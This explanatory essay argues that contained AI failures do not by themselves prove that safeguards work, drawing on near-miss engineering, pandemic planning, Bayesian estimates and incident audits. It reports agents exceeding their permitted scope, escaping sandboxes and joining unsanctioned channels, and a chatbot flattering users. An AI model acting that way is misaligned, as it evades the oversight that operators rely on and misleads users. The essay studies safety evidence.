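# Reading contained AI misbehavior as proof that existing safeguards work

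## What a near miss is, and the pandemic pattern applied to AI

Some people argue that contained AI misbehavior proves existing safeguards work. In the episodes they cite, an AI system did something its developers and users did not intend, little harm followed, and someone found the fault and either corrected it or withdrew the system. They take this as evidence that present safety practice is good enough. Whether the episode supports that conclusion depends on why the harm stayed small. Safety engineers have asked that question about power plants and aircraft for decades, and most of the vocabulary for discussing it comes from them.

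### Near misses and what keeps them small

A near miss is an event that could have ended in serious harm but did not, at least partly by chance. Corcoran (2004), in *Defining and Analyzing Precursors*, gives the example of a car that runs a red light at a busy intersection and hits nothing. People tend to take comfort from such events, and in experiments reported by Schneier (2015) in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, those who did so went on to underestimate the danger.

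The car's trip through the red light is also a *contained failure*, which means misbehavior whose harm stayed small, whether or not a safeguard limited it. A *safeguard* (or barrier) is a measure put in place beforehand to prevent, detect, stop or reverse a harmful event. A *safeguard success* is a contained failure that a designed safeguard stopped, and would also have stopped under somewhat worse conditions. For example, if another car had been crossing and an automatic emergency brake had stopped the first car short of it, that would be a safeguard success if the brake would also have worked at a somewhat higher speed or on a wet road.

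The car could have come through unharmed in other ways. The cross street may have been empty, or the other driver may have swerved. The driver at fault may have reconsidered and braked, or traffic may have been too slow for anyone to get hurt. Each of these is a *narrow escape*, a contained failure that stayed small because of chance, outsiders, the system's own restraint or its limited ability. It is also a narrow escape if the brakes held only because the road was dry.

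Corcoran, who worked in nuclear safety, puts the same thought as a sum. He calls an event with some but not all of the ingredients of an accident a precursor, and writes

accident = precursor + exacerbating factors − mitigating factors.

A harmless outcome therefore means that an exacerbating factor was missing (the crossing car), that a mitigating factor worked (the brake), or both. Corcoran wants investigators to ask of every near miss what kept it from being worse, and his best example is one where a safeguard worked. When the American submarine *Squalus* sank, rescuers saved half the crew with equipment that had never been used in a real emergency. Corcoran thinks the inquiry paid too little attention to the conditions that had made rescue possible, and it never advised commanders to hold test dives in water shallow enough for the unflooded compartments to survive. The submarine *Thresher*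 later sank, killing everyone aboard.

An essay on Apolitical, a website for public servants, treats a British extradition case as a near miss involving AI. In July 2026 the High Court recorded that formal submissions for the Crown Prosecution Service had cited two legal authorities that did not exist. The service said that generative AI may have produced them and blamed inadequate checking. The false citations had passed from one document into another and through an earlier stage of the case before anyone noticed them, ahead of the main hearing. The service apologized and reviewed 78 other cases by the same lawyer. The essay approves of this response but points out that the earlier stages had no check designed for this kind of error, so catching the next one might again depend on someone happening to doubt a citation.

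### The pandemic pattern

Public health offers the best-known case of people drawing too much comfort from contained failures. Between 2002 and 2016 the world met several dangerous new outbreaks that stopped short of becoming pandemics. Hallett (2024), in *Module 1 report*, the first report of the British public inquiry into Covid-19, gives these figures:

| Disease | Years | Recorded cases | Deaths | Widespread infection without symptoms |
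|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARS | 2002–2003 | 8,096 | 774 | No |
| MERS | 2012 onward | 2,519 | 866 | Not at first; more reports later |
| Ebola (West Africa) | 2013–2016 | 28,616 | 11,310 | No |
| Covid-19 | 2019 onward | Over 90% of people | About 22 million | Yes |

In *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable*, Fraser, Riley and colleagues (2004) modeled outbreaks using two numbers. *R*₀ is the average number of people one patient infects when nobody is immune, and θ is the share of those infections that happens before the patient has symptoms, or without any. If doctors isolate every patient perfectly at the first symptom, each patient still infects *R*₀ × θ others, so isolation alone ends the outbreak only if that product is below one. For SARS, the researchers estimated θ at under 11 percent and *R*₀ in Hong Kong at between 2 and 4, which keeps the product below 0.44.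 For pandemic influenza, they estimated θ at between 30 and 50 percent. A virus with an *R*₀ of 4 and a θ of 40 percent has a product of 1.6, so it spreads even with perfect isolation.

According to the review *Asymptomatic and presymptomatic transmission of SARS-CoV-2*, patients with MERS or Ebola grow more infectious as the illness goes on, and Ebola does not appear to spread before symptoms. This makes outbreaks easier to contain.

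The public health effort did help contain SARS. *Public Health Interventions and SARS Spread, 2003* credits containment largely to finding cases, isolating them and quarantining their contacts, and Fraser and colleagues also call the global response highly effective. But the virus left time for these measures to work, and *Epidemiology, transmission dynamics and control of SARS* (Anderson, Fraser and colleagues, 2004) concludes that "we were lucky this time round." Luck also affected which countries had epidemics. *Superspreading SARS Events, Beijing, 2003* judges that countries with imported cases probably escaped an epidemic more because no single patient infected many others than because they were prepared.

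British planners took an easy case as their standard. Hallett found that the health department had based its worst-case scenario for a new disease other than influenza solely on SARS. The 2019 version assumed that basic contact tracing would bring the outbreak under control and that 200 people would die in the United Kingdom, against 820,000 in an influenza pandemic. By June 2023, Covid-19 had killed more than 225,000 people there. Official risk assessments also referred year after year to a national contingency plan for SARS. The inquiry asked for the plan, received no UK-wide version, and doubts that one ever existed. Hallett calls the response to Ebola, which produced three British cases and no onward spread, a notable success in preparing for a small outbreak. The specialist program that followed commissioned eight airborne-isolation beds for England.

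Contained outbreaks did not have this effect everywhere. After MERS reached South Korean hospitals in 2015, the country built spare isolation capacity and a network of public and private laboratories that could expand testing quickly. Taiwan drew similar lessons from SARS. Both countries found and isolated Covid-19 cases fast in early 2020. The lessons a country drew from an earlier outbreak seem to have depended on whether it asked how the next one might be worse.

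### The preparedness index of 2019

In October 2019, weeks before the first known cases of Covid-19, the Economist Intelligence Unit, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and Johns Hopkins University's Center for Health Security published the Global Health Security Index. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What a Global Health Survey Found Months Before the Coronavirus Pandemic*, researchers used public information to answer 140 questions about each of 195 countries, then turned the answers into a score out of 100. The questions covered prevention, detection, rapid response, the health system, compliance with international norms and the country's general exposure to risk. The United States ranked first with 83.5 and the United Kingdom second. The average score was 40.2.

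The commentary *Should policy makers trust composite indices?* pointed out that by June 2020 both were among the worst-hit countries. Vietnam and New Zealand had done better than their scores suggested, and Fiji and Jamaica, ranked among the least prepared, had almost eliminated the disease. *The Global Health Security Index and Joint External Evaluation score* found only a poor correlation (*r* = 0.31) between a country's score and its early death rate.

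The Global Health Security Index measured the capacities a country had on paper, not whether its government would use them. In *Risky Business*, NTI, the index's co-publisher, objected that the United States' first place had never meant it was adequately prepared, since the index had also ranked it 175th for access to healthcare and given it zero for public confidence in government. Death counts are also imperfect evidence, because countries that test more find more deaths and older populations lose more people. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, compared the large countries of the European Union and the United Kingdom and found that higher scores went with more deaths early on, neither more nor fewer by the end of 2020, and fewer by July 2021. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* corrected for under-reporting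 and age and found that each additional 10 percent on the index went with about 10 percent fewer deaths after 300 days, though the margin of error extended to no effect.

The index's troubles suggest that confidence formed before a severe test can be badly wrong. They don't directly test whether containment is evidence of safety, because the index did not award its points for having contained SARS or Ebola. The British worst-case scenario is the closer precedent, since planners derived it from a contained outbreak.

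### The argument about AI

Applied to AI, the inference looks like this when every step is on the page:

1. An AI system misbehaved in a way that could have led to serious harm.
2. Little harm followed.
3. Little harm followed because the developer's safeguards caught or reversed the misbehavior.
4. Later misbehavior, including that of more capable systems, will resemble this episode in whatever let the safeguards succeed.
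5. Therefore present safeguards are sufficient.

Reading a contained incident as proof that existing safeguards work depends on two claims that a brief account of the incident can easily leave unstated. The first is that the safeguards caused the good outcome, which is false whenever the episode was a narrow escape. The second is that later failures will resemble earlier ones. That can be false even when the safeguards did work, which is roughly what happened to the planners who had seen contact tracing stop SARS.

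The evidence comes from four kinds of episode. In the first, a company finds that its chatbot is behaving badly and either patches it or rolls it back to the earlier version. In the second, an agent (an AI system that uses tools and takes many steps toward a goal without a person directing each one) destroys data or gets out of its sandbox (the isolated environment that should keep a system under test away from real networks), and its operators shut it down. In the third, researchers provoke misalignment in the laboratory by getting a model to pursue aims or take actions that its developers and users did not intend, then train the behavior away. In the fourth, a developer catches a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should refuse, and blocks the user who wrote it.

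The public record of such episodes is large but skewed. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, counts more than 1,200 incidents of harm or near misses in the AI Incident Database since late 2020, but warns that the database favors events that attract attention because it depends on journalists. It therefore undercounts both the successes and the failures of safeguards, since journalists will seldom hear of a fault that a safeguard stopped quietly on its first day and will not hear of misuse that nobody noticed.

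The better case for the reassuring reading is that engineering becomes safe when people find faults early, while they are minor, and fix them. This case does not require one harmless outcome to prove anything. Corcoran supports a version of it. He writes that, as a general rule, minor infractions have the same causes as serious accidents and each step up in severity is about ten times rarer, though he admits that the figure is anecdotal. Removing the causes of small failures therefore also prevents some large ones. South Korea after MERS is an example. On this view, a healthy safety program produces a long list of faults found and repaired. An AI developer that published no incidents would hardly be more reassuring. The essay on Apolitical also notes that a rise in reported near misses may only mean that staff have started to speak up.

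This is a good argument, and it credits the repair rather than the outcome. But it depends on someone recognizing the small failure as part of a path to a large one. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded, hot gas had leaked past the rubber seals of shuttle booster rockets on earlier launches, and the shuttles had returned safely. In Corcoran's account, those flights would have ended in disaster on a cold enough morning, yet the program did not recognize them as precursors. The argument also depends on the repair being made. A British exercise in 2016 simulated a large MERS outbreak and produced twelve actions, including a plan comparing quarantine with self-isolation at home. Hallett found that the health department never assigned the actions to anyone and left several unfinished, including the work on quarantine.

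### Where disease is a poor model for AI

Some differences between viruses and AI systems favor the reassuring reading. SARS-CoV-2 arose in nature, regardless of how well anyone had handled SARS, whereas an AI developer builds its next model, often by similar methods, and can examine it before anyone else uses it. Lessons from the last failure may therefore carry over better than the lessons of SARS did. Developers also decide how many people can use a model, which tools it has and what it can access, and they can withdraw it, which no health ministry could do with a virus. If a failure stayed small because the developer had deliberately limited the release, that limit was a safeguard that worked.

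The same control can also increase the risk, because developers mostly change AI systems to make them more capable. A virus may or may not become harder to contain, but a company sets out to make its next agent do more. If an earlier failure stayed small because the agent could do little, the company is removing the limit that kept it small. It may also deploy the next agent more widely because the earlier failure did little harm. A closer comparison than an epidemic would be a carmaker that took each harmless trip through a red light as proof that its brakes worked, then fitted a bigger engine and sold more cars.

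Capability also doesn't play quite the same role in AI that the timing of symptoms plays in disease. Hoffmann finds that the risk of harm has so far tracked models' capability only weakly, since many recorded harms involve simple, single-purpose systems. Epidemiologists can estimate θ by tracing contacts in the first weeks of an outbreak and learn whether isolation could work. AI developers have no comparable number in general use, so to find out whether a safeguard would hold under worse conditions, they have to create those conditions and test it.

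## How much a contained failure should change our estimate of the safeguards

Developers can't create every bad condition in advance, so they also have to learn from failures that have already happened. A contained failure is a reason to expect more dangerous events, because one happened, and it may be a reason to trust the safeguard, because something stopped the event. Treating the failure as proof that the safeguards work ignores the first reason.

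Safety engineers study near misses because of the first piece of news. According to the National Academy of Engineering's *The Accident Precursors Project* (2004), a committee report on warning signs in hazardous industries, the Concorde crash, the Paddington train crash in London and the explosion at the Morton Salt chemical plant followed near misses that involved some of the same events.

### One containment, then five

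Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief on new evidence, gives the size of the second piece of news. To compare two hypotheses about a safeguard, multiply the odds between them by the ratio of the chances that each gave to what happened:

odds after = odds before × P(contained, if the safeguard is good) ÷ P(contained, if it is poor).

Suppose a developer thinks it equally likely that its monitor stops 99% of dangerous events and that it stops only 60%. An agent then does something dangerous and the monitor stops it. The odds that the monitor has the 99% rate rise from 1:1 to 1.65:1 (0.99 ÷ 0.60), which raises the probability from 50% to about 62%. The change is small because a monitor with the 60% rate would probably have stopped the event too. Five containments in a row multiply the odds by 1.65 five times and bring the probability to about 92%.

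The developer also needs to know the chance that the next dangerous event will escape. It starts at 20.5%, the average of 1% and 40%. One containment lowers it to about 16%, and five lower it to 4%. Most of that 4% comes from the chance that the monitor is still the poor one.

The news that an event happened can outweigh the news that the monitor stopped it. Suppose the event happens at most once a year, with a yearly chance of either 10% or 60%, and the developer again thinks the two equally likely. The chance of an escape next year is then the 35% chance of an event times the 20.5% chance that the monitor misses it, or about 7%. If the event happens in the first year and the monitor stops it, the developer should become more confident in the monitor but also raise the chance of another event next year to 53%. The chance of an escape next year then rises to about 8%, so the single containment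 is slightly bad news. After five contained events in five years, the chance of an escape falls to 2.4%.

*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) proposes that companies routinely make this kind of update, starting with their industry's base rate for how often a failure leads to harm and revising it as their own incidents accumulate. The paper's probability of harm is conditional on how automated the system is, so the incident record of an agent whose every action a person approves doesn't carry over directly to an agent that acts alone.

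### When the event was harmless anyway

Both hypotheses so far assumed that the events were dangerous. A skeptic could say instead that the monitor stops only 60% of dangerous events, but that the events it has met so far were harmless. Perhaps the agent was trying passwords that had expired, and 99 times in 100 it would have got nowhere with no monitor at all. The ratio is now 0.99 ÷ 0.99, which is 1, so the odds do not move. (If the skeptic thinks the events were certain to fail, they move very slightly in the skeptic's favor.)

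| Contained events in a row | Belief in the good monitor, if the rival is a poor monitor | Chance the next dangerous event escapes | Belief in the good monitor, if the rival is "harmless anyway" | Chance the next dangerous event escapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 20.5% | 50% | 20.5% |
| 1 | 62% | 15.7% | 50% | 20.5% |
| 5 | 92% | 4.0% | 50% | 20.5% |
| 10 | 99% | 1.3% | 50% | 20.5% |

More containments of the same kind won't settle whether the safeguards stopped the agent or it would have failed anyway. The developer needs evidence that would look different in the two cases. The logs might show that the monitor cut off an action that had already begun to work. Or the developer could repeat the run in a closed copy of the environment with the monitor switched off and see how far the agent gets.

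Airlines have had this problem too. *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation* (Paté-Cornell, 2004) describes a popular airliner on which rare maintenance errors sometimes let the flaps and slats at the front of the wing drop on one side in flight. No accident followed, apparently because the drop never came at a critical moment. Safe landings alone could not show how dangerous the problem was, so Paté-Cornell's group calculated the chance of a drop during takeoff, landing or bad weather, and the airline changed its maintenance procedure.

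### The Space Shuttle's safe flights

Before the loss of *Challenger*, NASA officials accepted damaged booster seals for flight partly because earlier flights with damaged seals had returned safely. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the loss, compared this to Russian roulette in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report. He wrote that surviving one shot is "little comfort for the next."

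A player of Russian roulette already knows that one chamber in six holds a bullet, so surviving a shot teaches him nothing about the gun. Unless someone spins the cylinder again, the next shot is more dangerous than the last. AIHA's *Interpreting near misses*, an article for workplace safety professionals, warns against concluding from a run of near misses either that an accident is overdue or that the next event is bound to miss as well.

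Unlike the revolver's odds, the shuttle's were unknown, so each safe flight gave NASA some evidence that the risk was low, though not much. According to Feynman, working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, and management put it at 1 in 100,000. The shuttle had flown 24 times before *Challenger*'s last launch. The chance of 24 safe flights in a row was 79% if the engineers were right and nearly 100% if management was right. Someone who initially thought the two estimates equally likely should have ended up only 56% confident in management's.

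Feynman objected even more to how officials interpreted the damage itself. On one flight hot gas had eroded a seal to a third of its radius, and in an experiment a seal had failed only when cut a full radius deep. Officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman compared it to a bridge in which a beam has cracked a third of the way through. The builders did not design the beam to crack, so the crack shows that the design has failed, and the remaining two-thirds are not a safety margin. The erosion also varied from flight to flight for reasons nobody understood, so it could have been three times deeper the next time.

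NASA later repeated the mistake with the shuttle's heat-shield tiles. In 1990, Paté-Cornell and a colleague had estimated that the tiles would cause an accident about once in 1,000 flights, partly because technicians had found some that were poorly glued. NASA thought this was too high, since several flights had passed without losing a tile. A contractor redid the analysis using the rate at which tiles had fallen off in flight, one in 68 flights, and the estimate fell to 1 in 3,000. When two more tiles came off, the estimate went back to about 1 in 1,000. Paté-Cornell concludes that the contractor counted the wrong thing, because tiles fell off too rarely to support a good estimate, while weak glue showed the danger before any tile was lost.

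### What twenty contained events can establish

Doctors often have to interpret a treatment that has harmed nobody so far. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive the exact limit. If each event has a chance *p* of escaping, independently of the others, then *n* events in a row all end well with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the largest escape rate that the record leaves open at 95% confidence:

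upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

If safeguards have contained 20 dangerous events and let none through, the 95% upper limit on their escape rate is about 14%. A safeguard that let through one dangerous event in seven would still contain 20 in a row about one time in 20. For larger numbers, the upper limit is about 3 ÷ *n*, where *n* is the number of contained events. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this shortcut, called the rule of three, to surgeons who have never had a particular complication. It therefore takes about 300 contained events with no escapes to rule out an escape rate above 1%, and about 3,000 to rule out one above 0.1%.

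This limit is the highest escape rate that is plausible given the record, and the best estimate is usually lower. After 20 containments, someone who began by thinking every escape rate equally likely would expect a rate of about 4.5%, while someone who used the Jeffreys prior, another common way to represent ignorance, would expect 2.4%. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, cite such disagreements as a reason to base the starting belief on real knowledge. They also warn that a deliberately pessimistic figure can backfire in later calculations. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* similarly warns that combining several upper limits compounds the pessimism.

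An AI developer's best reply to the 14% figure is that it may have good reasons to trust a safeguard besides its record. A sandbox on a computer with no network connection needs few trials because engineers know why it works, but a language-model monitor needs many more because nobody can list all the inputs that would fool it. Prior knowledge can also count against a system. In the blog post *datasets that change the odds you exist*, Dynomight imagines someone who takes up juggling chainsaws and calls it safe after a few months without an accident. Those months are evidence of safety, but far too little to outweigh the reasons for thinking the hobby dangerous.

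The calculation also assumes that people notice every escape. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends that when a study reports zero events, reviewers ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. If a developer's monitoring detects only half of all escapes, 20 known containments and no known escapes are still consistent with an escape rate as high as about 24%. The estimate also depends on what counts as an escape. Aviation regulators counted a cracked turbine blade as a failure, but the shuttle program came to count only a blade that had broken completely, and Feynman noted that no engine had yet failed by that definition.

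### How often an agent tries, and how often it succeeds

Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, a preprint by a single author, splits the chance of an escape into two factors:

*e* = *a* × *b*.

The escape rate is *a* × *b*, where *a* is the chance that the agent, on a given attempt at its task, tries something outside the limits its operator has set, and *b* is the chance that the environment lets it succeed. An escape rate of 1% could come from an agent that almost never tries but meets no barrier when it does (*a* = 1%, *b* = 100%), or from one that tries every time against a barrier that almost always holds (*a* = 100%, *b* = 1%). In the first case the developer would want to restrict the agent's permissions, and in the second to find out why the agent keeps trying. The two factors are not fully independent, since what an agent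 tries depends on what the environment makes possible and on what has already failed.

Few experiments measure both how often a model attempts forbidden actions and how often it completes them. In one by Yu, Carroll and Bentley that Bouke analyzes, a model attempted forbidden actions in 82% of runs and completed them in 41%. In another, a model attempted them in 23 of 25 runs (92%) and completed them in three (12%). The tasks and models differed, so the comparison is loose, but someone who saw only the completed actions would have thought the second model behaved much better, even though it attempted them more often.

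The opposite mistake is to read a safeguard's success as evidence that agents are obedient. Researchers who tested whether more reasoning made agents less obedient found no unauthorized tool calls in 840 runs. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 0.4%. But the test environment blocked the forbidden tools, so *b* was zero and the rate would have been zero however often the agents tried. Agents probed the rules more often when the researchers set reasoning to the maximum.

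Bouke's model also counts how many attempts a run allows. Let *h* be the chance that a run ends on any one attempt, because the agent finishes the task, stops safely or escapes. If the chances stay constant, the probability of an escape within *K* attempts is

(*e* ÷ *h*) × [1 − (1 − *h*)ᴷ].

Suppose that on each attempt an agent has a 1% chance of finishing properly and a 1% chance of escaping. Over ten attempts, it escapes in about 9% of runs. Over 100 attempts, the same agent in the same sandbox escapes in about 43%. Agents may behave differently when they have more attempts, which could make the true figure higher or lower. A developer can't assume that a clean record on short runs will hold on long ones without testing long runs too.

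A report written after an escape describes only the attempt that worked, so it can't be used to estimate *a* or *b*. To estimate *b*, a reader would need to know how many attempts the environment blocked, and to estimate *a*, they would need to know in how many other steps and runs the agent stayed within its limits. Collecting more reports does not supply these numbers. Tamuz (2004), in *Understanding Accident Precursors*, found that the number of events people submit to voluntary aviation reporting systems rises and falls with their incentives to report. Such reports can uncover new dangers, but they can't show how common those dangers are.

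### Small chances over many runs

Escapes that are rare in a single run become likely when a developer runs many agents. If each run has a 0.1% chance of an escape and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one escape in 1,200 runs is 1 − 0.999^1200, or about 70%. That many runs is realistic, since about 1,200 agents shared an improvised message channel in the largest incident in Bouke's audit.

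Those agents were communicating, so the assumption of independence does not hold for them. Even agents that never communicate may fail together because they run on the same model or in the same flawed sandbox. If all 1,200 runs succeed or fail together, the chance of any escape is only 0.1%, but an escape would then happen in every run. If the failures almost never coincide, at least one escape is nearly certain. Agents that share what they find may also change each other's chances of escaping, which a calculation from single runs would miss.

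A developer who wanted no more than a 5% chance of any escape across 1,200 independent runs would need an escape rate below about 1 in 23,000 per run. It would take about 70,000 runs without an escape to show that from the track record alone.

### What the public record contains

Bouke's audit examines whether published records include the numbers needed for such estimates. It covers 22 incidents and 102 evaluations from January 2025 to September 2026 in which language-model agents acted over several steps. Twelve of the incidents happened in evaluations, six in internal tests and only one in ordinary deployment.

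| What the audit found | Count |
|---|---|
| **Incidents** | **22** |
| The agent had an effect outside its permitted scope | 20 |
| An environment meant to be isolated had open access to the internet | 19 |
| The agent carried on when it should have stopped or asked for help | 13 |
| The report is silent on whether the agent stopped | 5 |
| The agent could not have completed its task within its permitted scope | 6 |
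| The report leaves that unclear | 9 |
| **Evaluations** | **102** |
| Researchers recorded out-of-scope effects or broken task rules | 87 |
| They recorded safe stopping as an outcome of its own | 26 |
| They recorded both as separate outcomes | 20 |
| They did not separate running out of attempts from failing | 79 |
| They distinguished blocked attempts from successful ones, at least in part | 23 |
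| They published everything the full model needs | 0 |

Companies rarely publish reports about attempts that their sandbox blocked, so the figure of 20 incidents in 22 does not mean that barriers fail nine times in ten. The other two incidents were experiments designed to keep the effects inside a sandbox. Some escapes are also discovered late, and in one case the developer took nearly eight weeks to detect what its agent had done.

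Evaluation counts are more useful here because researchers could have recorded blocked attempts and safe stops. Most did not, so we cannot tell from their results whether a low escape rate came from a cautious agent or a strong barrier.

The audit has limits. Its questions come from Bouke's model, so they favor the data that model needs. The counts cover only the documents that one search found. When a second reader coded the incidents without seeing the first answers, the two agreed on safe stopping in 77% of cases, but on whether the task was possible within the rules in only 55%. Most disagreements about whether the task was possible arose because one reader inferred an answer where the other recorded "unknown." Bouke also recalculated the evaluation counts with every unclear answer counted one way, then the other, and the main conclusions held.

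### Why old records go out of date

Every calculation so far assumes that the next event is drawn from the same pool as the earlier ones. This assumption becomes less accurate as models improve. Suppose a tenth of the next model's attempts use methods that the present model could not manage. Twenty contained events from the present model would then be consistent with an escape rate of over 22%, compared with 14% before. Even a million contained events would be consistent with a rate of up to 10%, because none of them would have tested the new methods.

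Existing models behave differently under different settings. In OpenAI's account of the incident with 1,200 agents, as Bouke reads it, almost no agents joined the unsanctioned channel at the three lowest settings for reasoning effort, but about 7% did at the highest. Anyone judging the agents only by the low settings would have underestimated how often they joined at the highest. In experiments by Ying and colleagues that Bouke also reports, agents never went out of bounds in two of four test conditions, but did so in 55% of runs when the researchers both weakened the agents' instructions about limits and gave them an opportunity to exceed those limits.

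Safeguards also change. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) gives a numerical example of an aircraft that uses machine learning to keep its position on the runway. Its operators relax one safeguard, letting the aircraft stray further than the approved design allows before the system switches off. Updating the estimates of the safeguards with operating data raises the calculated chance of the accident from about 1.6 to 2.4 in 100,000. After a further update, the risk exceeds the acceptable level, but an observer who counted only accidents would see no change if no harm had occurred.

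### When a clean record counts

A clean record is good evidence when a poor safeguard would probably have failed by now. That requires enough potentially harmful events to expose a weak safeguard, and someone looking hard for escapes. The events also have to resemble future ones, so a record from the same model, with the same permissions and length of run, is much stronger evidence than one from its predecessor.

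A record of failures can also justify some confidence if people have studied each failure and know how long the system has run. The space shuttle's main engines had run for about 250,000 seconds and failed seriously about 16 times. Thirteen of those failures came in the first half of that time and three in the second, after engineers had investigated the problems and fixed many of them. Feynman accepted this as progress, but he still thought it reasonable to expect at least one new surprise in the next 250,000 seconds, or about a 1 in 500 chance per engine per mission. Management's estimate for the engines was 1 in 100,000.

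## Chatbot rollbacks and postmortems told as proof of oversight

Like the shuttle's engineers, AI companies can point to faults they have investigated and fixed. When a chatbot misbehaves, a company may *roll back* to the earlier version and then publish a *postmortem*, a written account of the incident, its causes and the changes that followed. Someone who hears of the fault, the rollback and the explanation within one week may well conclude that the company has its product under control.

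Every rollback follows a release that should not have happened, so the checks before release had already failed. Readers can still judge the oversight after release by who noticed the harm, how quickly the company decided to act and withdrew the model, what it restored, and whether it understood the fault.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used every week. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and a longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

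OpenAI shapes a chatbot's manner partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The April update combined changes to how the model used feedback, memory and recent data, and each had looked beneficial on its own. One was a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and people often approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

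The update then went through the company's release checks:

| Check before release | Result | Why it did not stop the update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations of ability and personality | Generally good | They were not broad or deep enough to catch sycophancy |
| Safety evaluations | Good | They dealt mostly with malicious users |
| A/B test (comparing versions on a small share of users) | Users liked the update | Flattery raises approval |
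| Hands-on testing by experts | Some testers felt that the model was slightly off | Managers gave more weight to the other results |
| Evaluation for sycophancy | None in the release process | |

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had opened an internal discussion channel about an update's sycophancy before its release. OpenAI's own guidelines already discouraged sycophancy, and its competitor Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022. But users who got the update in an A/B test were more likely to come back every day, and OpenAI released it. The company later called this the wrong decision. In OpenAI's defense, Interconnects, a newsletter about AI research, observes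 that odd models are common in development and that it can be very hard to say what is off about one.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. Users complained at once. When one jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe," the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI was also monitoring early use, and on Sunday night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. Most users had the update for about four days.

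Few industries could reverse a change for half a billion customers in a day, and OpenAI deserves credit for doing so. It deserves less credit for detecting the fault, which was so obvious that people were joking about it. A stronger test is whether OpenAI would also have removed a milder form of the same fault, which the version it restored had.

That version dated from late March and, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that To Vima republished, was still sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had complained publicly that the last couple of updates were too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept the March version to preserve its gains in math, science and coding. The rollback therefore replaced the version users were mocking with one that still flattered hundreds of millions of people, though less conspicuously.

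The most serious reports concern private conversations in which users showed signs of self-harm or distress. OpenAI's investigators were searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for those signs. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to the hospital and three died. One of the dead was Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March and took his own life in April. The chatbot had sometimes suggested a crisis line, but it had also discouraged him from confiding in his family. Those conversations began before the April update, so rolling it back could not have prevented them. These cases do not show how many of the crises the chatbot caused, and the claims in lawsuits over several of them are still unproven.

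After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat behavior problems as grounds for blocking a launch even when other measurements looked good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, try an opt-in trial phase and announce even subtle updates. Some evidence suggests that it learned from the episode. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August, flattered users less. Psychiatrists at Stanford found it better at recognizing mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation.

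After users of GPT-4o protested, OpenAI soon restored it for paying subscribers. The model stayed in ChatGPT until February 2026, more than nine months after the rollback. In its public notice, OpenAI (2026) said that newer models had improved and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. People briefed on the decision told the *Journal* that officials had also found the model's potential for harm difficult to contain.

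### Bing in 2023, Grok in 2025 and 2026

Companies had publicly limited misbehaving chatbots before this. In February 2023, Microsoft added a chatbot based on OpenAI's technology to its search engine, Bing. In long conversations, it made threats and told a newspaper columnist that it loved him. Microsoft explained in *The new Bing & Edge* that very long chats could "confuse" the model, and it limited users to five turns per conversation (a turn is one question and one reply) and 50 per day. Four days later, in a post that TipRanks quoted, the company raised the limits to six and 60 because users wanted longer chats. They later rose to ten and 120, according to Windows Central's *Everything new for Bing*.

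The cap did not fix the problem with long chats, but it was a sensible safeguard because it kept the chatbot in conditions where it mostly behaved well. Once Microsoft began to relax the cap, safety again depended on how the model handled longer conversations. Such conversations remained a problem for the industry. In August 2025, after Raine's parents sued, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations, although the cause may not have been the same as Bing's.

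Elon Musk's company xAI has given more explanations than Microsoft did, and they have held up less well. On May 14, 2025, its chatbot Grok, which answers users on the social network X, began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa when asked about dogs and baseball. A *New York Times* reporter was the first to document this. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" of the system prompt, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). It had given much the same explanation in February, when it blamed a former OpenAI employee for instructions that shielded Musk and Donald Trump from criticism. This time it promised to publish its prompts, tighten its reviews and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team.

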